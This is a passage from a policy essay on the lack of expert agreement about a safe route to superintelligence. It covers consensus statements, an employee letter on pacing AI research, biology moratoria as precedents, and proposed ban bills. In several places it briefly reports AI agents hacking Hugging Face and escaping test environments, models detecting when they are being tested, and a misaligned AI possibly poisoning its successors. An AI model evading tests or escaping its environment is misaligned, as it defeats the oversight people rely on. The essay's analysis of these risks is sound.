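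A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated version. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list contributors from the leading US developers and from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They endorse four areas of research, adding the last of them to the three from 2025:

- Risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities, studies of AI's effects on society and estimates of the risk of losing control.
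- Trustworthy development, which means specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result.
- Control, which means monitoring systems, intervening when they misbehave and finding ways to restrain very capable ones.
- Societal resilience, which includes tracking AI systems in use, responding to incidents and building institutions to deal with AI agents.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers similar topics. The UK government published it in February 2026, with more than 90 named contributors. After chapters on AI's capabilities and risks, a chapter on managing those risks covers company practices, technical safeguards, monitoring, resilience and open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The Singapore writers describe their document as a complement to this report, focused on the research agenda.

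Casper and colleagues come close to the insufficiency claim in places, but they mostly discuss present-day harm. They write that efforts to prevent harm "alone are insufficient" because misuse and malfunctions are increasing, so they added resilience. They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had used them. So they see both poor incentives and missing techniques as part of the problem for today's systems.

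Their concerns about more capable systems bear more directly on superintelligence. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI. Casper and colleagues warn that people may struggle to understand and verify that supervision, and they want research on how to check it. Scalable oversight and automated alignment research both depend on such checks. These contributors, some of whom work for the developers, therefore regard an essential part of the developers' plans as unfinished.

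The way the writers reached agreement limits what that agreement shows. They tried to include topics suggested by researchers from every sector, and a list can grow this way without everyone supporting every item. A researcher who believes in mathematical proof can find verification on the list, and one who prefers monitoring can find control, even if each expects the other's work to fail. Casper and colleagues also observe that agreeing on research priorities has "little to no competitive cost". That makes it easier for rival companies and governments to agree, but it also makes their agreement less impressive than if they had to give up an advantage.

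### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and the signatories see "a real risk" that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

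The letter's aim is to be able to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Its supporters don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and signatories didn't have to agree on when a slowdown would be necessary.

A copy of the list from the first day, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By the next day there were 1,224. The signatories worked at AI companies, but not all were AI experts, since the list includes recruiters and sales staff.

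Unlike the other statements, this one has a rough estimate of how many people could have signed. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes estimates, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind had signed by the first evening. Many employees may not have seen the letter by then, so these low figures don't show that the rest disagreed. Support was much stronger among company leaders. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

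Many signatories disagree about alignment. Rohin Shah's plan at DeepMind is to extend today's training methods. Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence. Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's attempt to automate alignment research, signed as well. The letter doesn't endorse any alignment method, so they could all sign it without giving up their technical opinions.

They don't agree about pacing either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thought planning would be better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the companies design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. At the other extreme, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote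 that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Ball signed too, nine months after he criticised the petition on superintelligence.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but thought it had been softened too much. He most harshly criticized the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as basically good and in need of some caution, when he sees it as closer to an explosive. The letter gives three reasons why society may need to buy time, and he considered "address emerging risks" the strongest but ambiguous. He argued that a reader might take it to mean fixing the faults that had let AI agents escape their test environment, while some signatories meant preventing AI from replacing humanity. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to "stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. Zvi agreed with much of this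 but defended the letter. He thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop".

The letter also complicates Tegmark's division into camps, since someone can take part in the race and still want a coordinated slowdown. Amodei was among the chief executives who didn't sign the petition for a prohibition, but he did sign this request for the means to slow everyone down.

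### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the July letter. In September they and 20 others, including Hinton, Bengio and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, published a paper on the danger that had prompted it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considers whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. Co-authors of a paper accept a longer and more detailed argument than people who sign a letter, though they aren't a representative sample either.

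AI researchers improve AI software, and the better software provides more or better AI researchers, creating a feedback loop. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up once AI does all the research if r is above 1, and gradually fades if r is below 1.

Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At their average, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6, with each doubling taking about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than today. But the estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1. The calculation also assumes that AI has fully automated the research and that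 shortages of computing power or data don't slow it down. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, but they don't predict that it will happen.

Their view of safety is close to the insufficiency claim. They call the reliable use of AI systems for oversight "an unsolved challenge", citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and add that recent models have become harder to oversee. They warn that if people step back from the research, a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors. Critics make the same objection to automated alignment research. But they also write that AI might speed up safety research.

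Chan and colleagues recommend that governments learn more about how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. One option is to let companies continue only if they have "adequate safety measures". The authors give robust monitoring as an example, but don't claim that it would make a superintelligence safe. So a co-author from OpenAI and one from an independent institute can both support the requirement while disagreeing about what would satisfy it.

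### Why broad coalitions leave out routes

| Document | Who accepted it | Closest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Heads of AI companies, researchers and others | Practice agreement: reducing the risk should be a priority |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Over 71,000 people, including leading AI researchers | It relies on the minimal claim, and implies that scientists don't yet agree superintelligence will be safe |
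| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | More than 100 participants each time | Practice agreement on areas of research |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | More than 90 contributors | Practice agreement, plus the insufficiency claim for one method, oversight by AI, as Chan and colleagues cite it |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,224 employees of AI companies | Practice agreement: tools for slowing down are worth having |
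| Intelligence explosion paper, 2026 | 22 authors | Practice agreement on policy, plus the insufficiency claim for oversight by AI |

These documents are less independent than their number suggests, and where they agree, it is partly because the same people helped to write them. Bengio signed the 2025 petition, helped steer the Singapore Consensus and is an author of both the international report and the paper on an intelligence explosion. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer in Singapore in 2026 and an author of the same two publications. Tegmark, whose institute organised the petition, also sat on the Singapore steering committee.

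None of the documents commits its supporters to a particular way of making superintelligence safe, partly because fewer people would sign if it did. Suppose 100 experts would sign a statement that AI risk deserves more attention, and 60 of them also think scalable oversight would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Adding the claim about oversight would lose 40 signatures. Organisers who want the longest possible list will leave it out, even though most of their supporters believe it.

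People who disagree about every technical method can still agree to a prohibition, because not building something requires no method. They can support a request for tools to slow down for much the same reason. Both are also addressed to governments, which can act on them without choosing between safety methods such as debate and formal verification.

If a short letter doesn't include a route to safe superintelligence, that is therefore only weak evidence that experts don't agree on one. The Singapore Consensus doesn't include one either, and this is stronger evidence because the document is long enough to discuss particular methods and is meant to guide research funding. If the contributors had broadly agreed that one method was enough, they would have had a strong reason to say so, since funders could then have put most of their money into finishing it. Instead, they present verification,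 monitoring and control as problems that still need research.

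## How consensus conditions have worked in other sciences

The October 2025 petition would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Biologists have set similar conditions on their own work. The halt they began in 1974 on moving genes between species has ended, but the conditions they set in 2015 for editing the genes of future children and in 2024 for building mirror-image bacteria remain in place.

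None of these conditions quite matches the petition's. The biologists of 1974 wanted either better knowledge of the danger or better containment. Those of 2015 wanted both safety questions resolved and agreement across society, and those of 2024 want compelling evidence.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had put bacterial genes into SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Berg later recalled in *Nature* that several colleagues feared bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer, so he put off his experiments.

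In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The 11 signers admitted that they had few data and were worried about a potential rather than demonstrated danger.

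The halt was to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Requiring only one of these made the condition much easier to meet than requiring both. If each had an independent 50% chance of happening within ten years, there would be a 75% chance of at least one happening in that time, but only a 25% chance of both.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the halt. Most were American scientists, though companies and government agencies also sent representatives (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). Many of the people judging the risk presumably wanted to get on with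 the research.

Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the paused research on recombinant DNA should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks, with stricter levels for riskier experiments. A few experiments stayed on hold, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

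The participants did not know whether the work was safe. The organisers wrote that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms. But participants had realised they could engineer bacteria too weak to multiply outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They relied on better containment, the second half of the condition, although the first half had not been met.

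This is closer to route consensus than anything experts have signed about superintelligence. Most participants accepted one method, containment, as good enough for most experiments, and listed those for which it wasn't.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules in 1976. Some experiments required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. If someone spilled a flask holding a trillion of them, about 10,000 would survive, so physical barriers mattered too. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money from anyone who broke the rules. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could amend the rules as scientists learned more.

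James Watson signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Later evidence supports his view of the danger, but nobody had that evidence in 1974, and seven months was a short delay for the sake of caution.

### Editing the genes of future children

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that a resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. In December 2015, the scientific academies of the United States, the United Kingdom and China held a summit on it in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the 12 organisers, who included Berg and David Baltimore, supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

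They called any clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application was appropriate. They also wanted regulators to oversee any such use. They judged that no proposed use yet met these criteria.

The petition on superintelligence has almost the same structure, with one condition for scientists and one for the public. But the 2015 organisers wanted agreement on each application. Society could accept gene editing to prevent a fatal disease and still reject it for making children taller, whereas the petition treats superintelligence as a single thing to permit or prohibit.

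The organisers stopped short of calling for a ban or a moratorium, as Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported. They also spoke only for themselves. The summit was never meant to produce a consensus among participants, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*. The organisers left regulation to each country and asked the academies to set up a permanent international forum, but they didn't say who would decide when society had reached a consensus.

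In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) opens with the 2015 verdict that such use would be irresponsible. A Chinese court sent He to prison in 2019. The organisers of a third summit, in 2023, still considered heritable editing unacceptable.

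He Jiankui broke a condition that nobody could enforce in advance. The condition may still have discouraged others, and it gave his critics a published standard to judge him by. Punishing the first violator might come too late with superintelligence. An edited gene takes generations to spread, but a misaligned superintelligence could copy itself as soon as it had access to enough computers.

### Mirror bacteria

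Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets partly by molecular shape, so both might fail to stop it.

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists argued that nobody should, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They want funders to refuse to support the work, and they would prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They propose no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which could serve as longer-lasting drugs.

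Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror organisms themselves. The synthetic biologist John Glass recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that "everybody" thought the idea was cool when researchers discussed it at a workshop in 2019. By 2025, Glass was saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea (quoted in BBC Science Focus, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). Agreement among scientists who have given up a project they wanted is better evidence than agreement among people who opposed it from the start. The 38 still chose to write together, so an outside check was useful. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

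The scientists think the solution that ended the DNA moratorium would not work here. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve out of that dependence. Someone could also remove the safeguard on purpose, or follow the published method and leave it out. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

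Not everyone thinks the danger is so great. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and should work on mirror cells. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but says the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is less certain.

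Researchers can study some of these questions without building anything dangerous, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments. If the results were reassuring, somebody would still have to decide whether they were "compelling", and the 38 scientists didn't say who.

So far the restraint has held. The scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and several US funders have said they won't pay for it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, though Ireland found in February 2026 that no major scientific body had imposed one. But this restraint hasn't been tested much, because experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away.

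It is harder to agree on where to stop. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs more cheaply but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists regard building one as a red line, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, warned in BBC Science Focus against drawing the line just short of disaster, because even a small overstep would then put the world at risk.

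In July 2026, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's researchers think it may be too late to regulate by trial and error once a viable organism exists, according to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about superintelligence.

### Comparing the cases with superintelligence

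| | Recombinant DNA | Germline editing | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could researchers test safety in small steps? | Yes, starting with weakened bacteria | Partly, in cells, embryos and animals, but effects on a person may take a lifetime to appear | They can test the parts, but not the whole organism safely | They can test weaker systems, but disagree about how far the results carry over |
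| How many actors could proceed alone? | Many laboratories, most of them dependent on one funder in the US | Any team with the skills and access to embryos | None yet, though falling costs could change that | A small number of companies, in more than one country |
| How strong were the commercial incentives? | Weak in 1974, with no practical applications yet | Moderate, with few cases of compelling medical benefit | Weak, since there are other ways to make mirror molecules | Very strong |
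| Did a body exist to declare the condition met? | Yes, the Asilomar meeting and then the NIH | No international body | No | No |

Several writers on AI have looked to the DNA moratorium for guidance. Rogers (2023) compared the 1974 letter with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. The AI letter asked for a pause of at least six months, close to the seven months that the DNA halt lasted. Biologists observed the moratorium, but no leading AI developer paused.

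A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* cites the moratorium as proof that strong consensus and moral pressure can work without a law. He also mentions the voluntary international guidelines that keep spacecraft from contaminating other planets. Josh Thorsteinson, who writes about AI safety, doubts that a voluntary moratorium on AI would work, and expects it to be much harder to achieve than the pause before Asilomar.

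Thorsteinson has the stronger case. The commenter is right that no law enforced the DNA moratorium, but the NIH made compliance with the rules that replaced it a condition of its funding. No single funder has that leverage over the AI companies, which would also give up far more revenue than the biologists did.

A halt on superintelligence might also have to last much longer than the seven-month DNA moratorium. Suppose ten companies could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance per year of breaking a halt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 6% over seven months and 87% over 20 years. The DNA moratorium is therefore weak evidence that a long halt would hold.

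The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws a different lesson, that oversight and innovation need not conflict. That was true of recombinant DNA research, where biologists could start with weakened bacteria and relax the rules as they gathered evidence. DeepMind's safety team hopes for something similar with AI. But biologists learned quite a lot from experiments on weakened bacteria about the bacteria they planned to use next, whereas experts dispute how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from today's.

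Mirror bacteria are a better comparison for anyone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible. As with superintelligence, researchers can study the components or weaker versions but can't safely test the thing they fear most. The incentives are very different, though. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Scientists can therefore give up the bacteria and keep most of the benefits.

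A similar bargain would be possible for AI if narrower systems could provide much of the value of superintelligence, as Carlsmith suggests they might. But companies use the same methods to build their most useful products and their most capable systems, so it would be hard to draw a line between them. Biologists disagree about whether to allow even one molecular machine, though they have a clearer idea of what a finished mirror bacterium would be than AI researchers have of superintelligence.

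Violations of a halt on superintelligence would be easier to detect than violations of a halt on germline editing, as long as better methods don't make training much cheaper. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a supply of embryos, but training the most capable AI takes enormous data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that cheaper techniques could likewise allow a wider range of people to attempt to create mirror organisms. It recommends agreeing on red lines well before that happens, perhaps through a dedicated global forum.

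Three cases are too few to show which of the four differences matters most. Recombinant DNA research moved in small steps, faced weak commercial incentives and had a body that could end the halt, so any of these might explain why it went well. Governments could probably create such a body more easily than the other two conditions. But the Asilomar participants could end their halt only because they had a containment method to approve. Participants in a similar meeting on superintelligence would have to choose among routes that even their supporters call unfinished.

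## What the lack of agreement implies for policy advocacy

The lack of an agreed way to build superintelligence safely is only one part of the case for banning it, though campaigners often treat it as reason enough. The case also depends on claims about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether a ban could be enforced. Other people have drawn quite different conclusions from the same disagreement.

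### The argument for a prohibition

The argument has four premises:

1. If someone builds superintelligence without a method that makes it safe, the result could be a disaster that nobody can reverse.
2. Experts do not agree that any known route would be enough.
3. If nobody builds superintelligence, it cannot cause that disaster.
4. Governments can stop everyone from building it at an acceptable cost.

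The minimal claim is the third premise, and it doesn't support the other three. Someone who says "the only superintelligence we know to be safe is the one nobody builds" is right, but hasn't shown that a disaster is likely, that existing methods are inadequate or that a ban would work.

Many experts accept the first premise because it says only that a disaster could happen. The second is probably true, since no plan, survey or joint statement shows that experts agree on a route, although no survey has asked the question directly. But "experts do not agree that this is enough" is a weaker claim than "this is not enough", and neither determines how much risk is acceptable. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, building is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. If a disaster would be only ten times as bad, the limit is about 9%. Two people who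 both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree about whether to build while agreeing on all the facts.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one 40%, and the careful one has an 80% chance of finishing first. Without a ban, the overall risk is 16%. With a ban that the careful developer always obeys, the risk falls to 8% if the ban stops the careless developer 80% of the time, but rises to 20% if it stops the careless developer only half the time. The third premise is equally true in both cases.

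Campaigners have proposed ways to enforce a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti calls for a coalition of strong countries to ban it at home and prevent anyone else from building it. The coalition would sign agreements with other countries and use the West's control over AI chips to verify compliance. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted a British bill for this purpose.

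Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban (Browne 2026). This argument works if governments believe that nobody can control the technology. A government whose own scientists say they have found a way to control it has a strong reason to go first, and while experts disagree about routes, any government can find some experts who are optimistic. The lack of agreement that supports the second premise therefore makes the fourth harder to achieve.

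### MIRI's case for a ban without wider agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can support a ban while disagreeing about nearly everything else. On their book's website, *Aligned to whom?* discusses whose values a superintelligence should have. It separates two questions: whether to rush ahead now, and what to do with superintelligence if people ever learn to build it safely. They think only the first is urgent. They call the second "a trap" for now because it makes superintelligence look like a prize, which encourages countries to race for it.

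On this view, supporters of a ban needn't agree on whose values matter, or even on whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares favour having the AI work out what all living people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, but they don't ask anyone to accept this answer in order to support a ban. The same reasoning applies to technical routes, since a ban doesn't require anyone to choose one.

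But MIRI argues for a ban on the ground that rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone, and experts don't agree on that either. Garriga-Alonso expects current strategies to be enough, and the median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate might still support a ban, but would have to weigh its downsides, which someone who thinks everyone's death is nearly certain can ignore.

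### Dean Ball's objections

Ball and Tegmark argued at length about the October 2025 petition in Liron Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. He thinks dangerous AI is possible, but less likely than Tegmark thinks it is.

He first objected that a law banning superintelligence could not define it without also banning things people want. He imagined an AI that has solved the great open problems in mathematics, speeds up science and outperforms every lawyer and programmer. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doubts that it would threaten humanity, but many definitions would forbid it.

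Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to convince independent experts that the risk of each is small enough. He compared this with nuclear power, saying that a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

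This answers the problem of definition well, but it changes the policy. As Ball pointed out, Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. A regulator could license a product that many scientists distrusted, or refuse one that most of them thought safe, so scientific consensus would no longer decide which products were allowed.

Ball's second objection is that a ban would prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, he said, "you have to actually build the thing to some extent" and study it under restrictions.

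Zvi agrees that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, but says the same is true of most things, and that people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Simeon, another participant in the online argument, thinks developers can establish safety before they build. Tegmark's reactor calculation is an example, since engineers do it on paper, but they can do it only because they understand the physics and have tested the parts. Regulators should want a similar calculation for superintelligence, but developers could not supply one now because nobody has an equivalent theory of how a superintelligence would fail.

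Still, Ball's objection does not make building superintelligence any safer. If building one is the only way to find out whether it is safe, the first test could be the irreversible failure that the ban is meant to prevent. But he has shown that a consensus condition might never be met. This problem is less serious if researchers can learn a lot from systems just below the threshold, which a ban on superintelligence alone would leave legal. An expert who thinks results carry over from one generation of AI to the next should expect the ban to end one day.

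Ball also expects governments to assign the permitted research to one approved group, which would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He thinks that monopoly could be dangerous too.

Zvi thought that Ball offered only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as possible or creating a global body with unchecked power, and that there must be others. Simeon noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why even Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Kokotajlo saw the petition as common sense but thought it still needed a detailed policy. These replies show that a monopoly isn't inevitable, but none of the four writers described who would do the research instead.

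A permanent ban would not require an approved project, because nobody would need permission to work towards lifting it. That may be why Ball wouldn't have objected if the petition had said "never". A condition for lifting the ban makes it more acceptable to people who want superintelligence eventually, but also creates the need for such a project.

Ball also worried that a regulator wouldn't limit itself to preventing catastrophes. AI will threaten many established businesses and professions, and he expects them to press for other rules, such as a ban on causing job losses. Tegmark asked whether it was reasonable for superintelligence to face fewer rules than sandwiches. Ball answered that developers are already liable for harm they cause through recklessness or gross negligence, but he conceded that lawsuits can't deal with disasters that would cost more than any company owns. Both men therefore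 agree that the worst risks need something beyond liability. Ball would rather deal with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, at the points where they could do harm.

### What the British and American bills would do

Lawmakers in both countries proposed bans in September 2026. Neither proposal contains a consensus condition.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Developing one would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of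 its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban. Parliament could repeal the law at any time, but the draft doesn't specify when it should consider doing so. A working alignment method wouldn't help a defendant much. Someone charged with intentionally developing superintelligence couldn't use compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. On a charge of recklessness, the court would disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one, although a judge would have to consider safety measures when passing sentence.

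ControlAI would also ban AI systems from carrying out substantial AI research unless a person approved each important stage in advance. Under such a ban, Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers could well have been a crime in Britain. Supporters of the ban can reply that automated research is probably the fastest way to superintelligence. But it is also the developers' preferred plan for making superintelligence safe, so the ban would close off one way experts might come to agree on how to build it safely.

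The draft does guard against one of Ball's fears. Before imposing precautions on other AI development, the home secretary would have to publish reasons for thinking they go no further than the danger requires, and would then have to review those reasons at least every six months.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a separate pause on advanced AI in general. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The summary gives no condition for ending it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. Expert advisers would help the department,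 but the pause could end without their agreement.

During the American bill's pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Alignment training is a form of fine-tuning, so the pause would apparently stop much of the safety research on the most capable models. This part of the bill supports Ball's fear that a ban would stop existing research.

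It also supports his worry about definitions. Sanders and Casar's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would include Ball's useful mathematician and lawyer, and perhaps some existing models. The Standard describes the bill's definition as AI that *surpasses* people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. ControlAI's definition depends on whether a system could defeat the authorities. That would leave more of the useful AI legal, but a court might struggle to apply it to a system that had never tried to do so.

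Neither proposal is close to becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the British bill, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government thinks the bill is the wrong approach. Ministers are considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In September, Out-Law thought the American proposal was unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress. Voters have since given Democrats majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it.

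Miotti cites the October 2025 petition as a sign of growing support for an international ban. But its signatories asked for a ban that could be lifted under certain conditions, and the bills include no such conditions. Some signatories, such as Stephen Fry, would probably welcome a ban without them. Others, such as Yoshua Bengio, want scientists to find a safe way forward, so campaigners can't assume that every signatory supports the bills.

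### Who gets to decide that a route is safe

Without a law, the decision to build falls to whichever developer is most confident. Suppose five developers assess the same unsafe route, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. One developer is enough to cause a disaster even if the other four refuse to build, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

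A rule that more developers must agree reduces the danger, but it also blocks good routes. If each developer recognises a safe route 80% of the time, the results are:

| Who must approve | Chance that an unsafe route goes ahead | Chance that a safe route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three | 6% | 6% |
| At least four | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

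A simple majority vote makes the fewest mistakes overall if safe and unsafe routes are equally common, but approving an unsafe route is worse than blocking a safe one, which developers can propose again. If all five members had to agree but reassessed independently every few years, a safe route would have a 70% chance of approval within three rounds, and an unsafe one would have a 0.1% chance. This is a good argument for a strict rule when failure is irreversible and delay does little harm. The argument is weaker when delay is dangerous, for example because a secret project is catching up.

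These figures hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently, and real companies may not. Researchers move between companies, which use similar methods and all profit from believing that a route works. If all five developers always made the same mistakes, an unsafe route would have a 20% chance of going ahead whichever rule they used. That is lower than the 67% chance when mistakes are independent and any one developer can go ahead alone, but consulting the other four would not reduce it.

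The five developers' errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared misconception leads all five to approve an unsafe route, and that they otherwise err independently, with each still wrong 20% of the time overall. Compared with fully independent errors, the chance that at least one approves the route falls to 50%, but the chance of a majority approving it rises from 6% to 11%, and the chance of all five approving it rises from 0.03% to 10%. Adding more developers of the same kind would not bring either of those last two figures below 10%. An assessor with different training and no stake in the result would help more, which is a reason to want outside experts, as Tegmark does.

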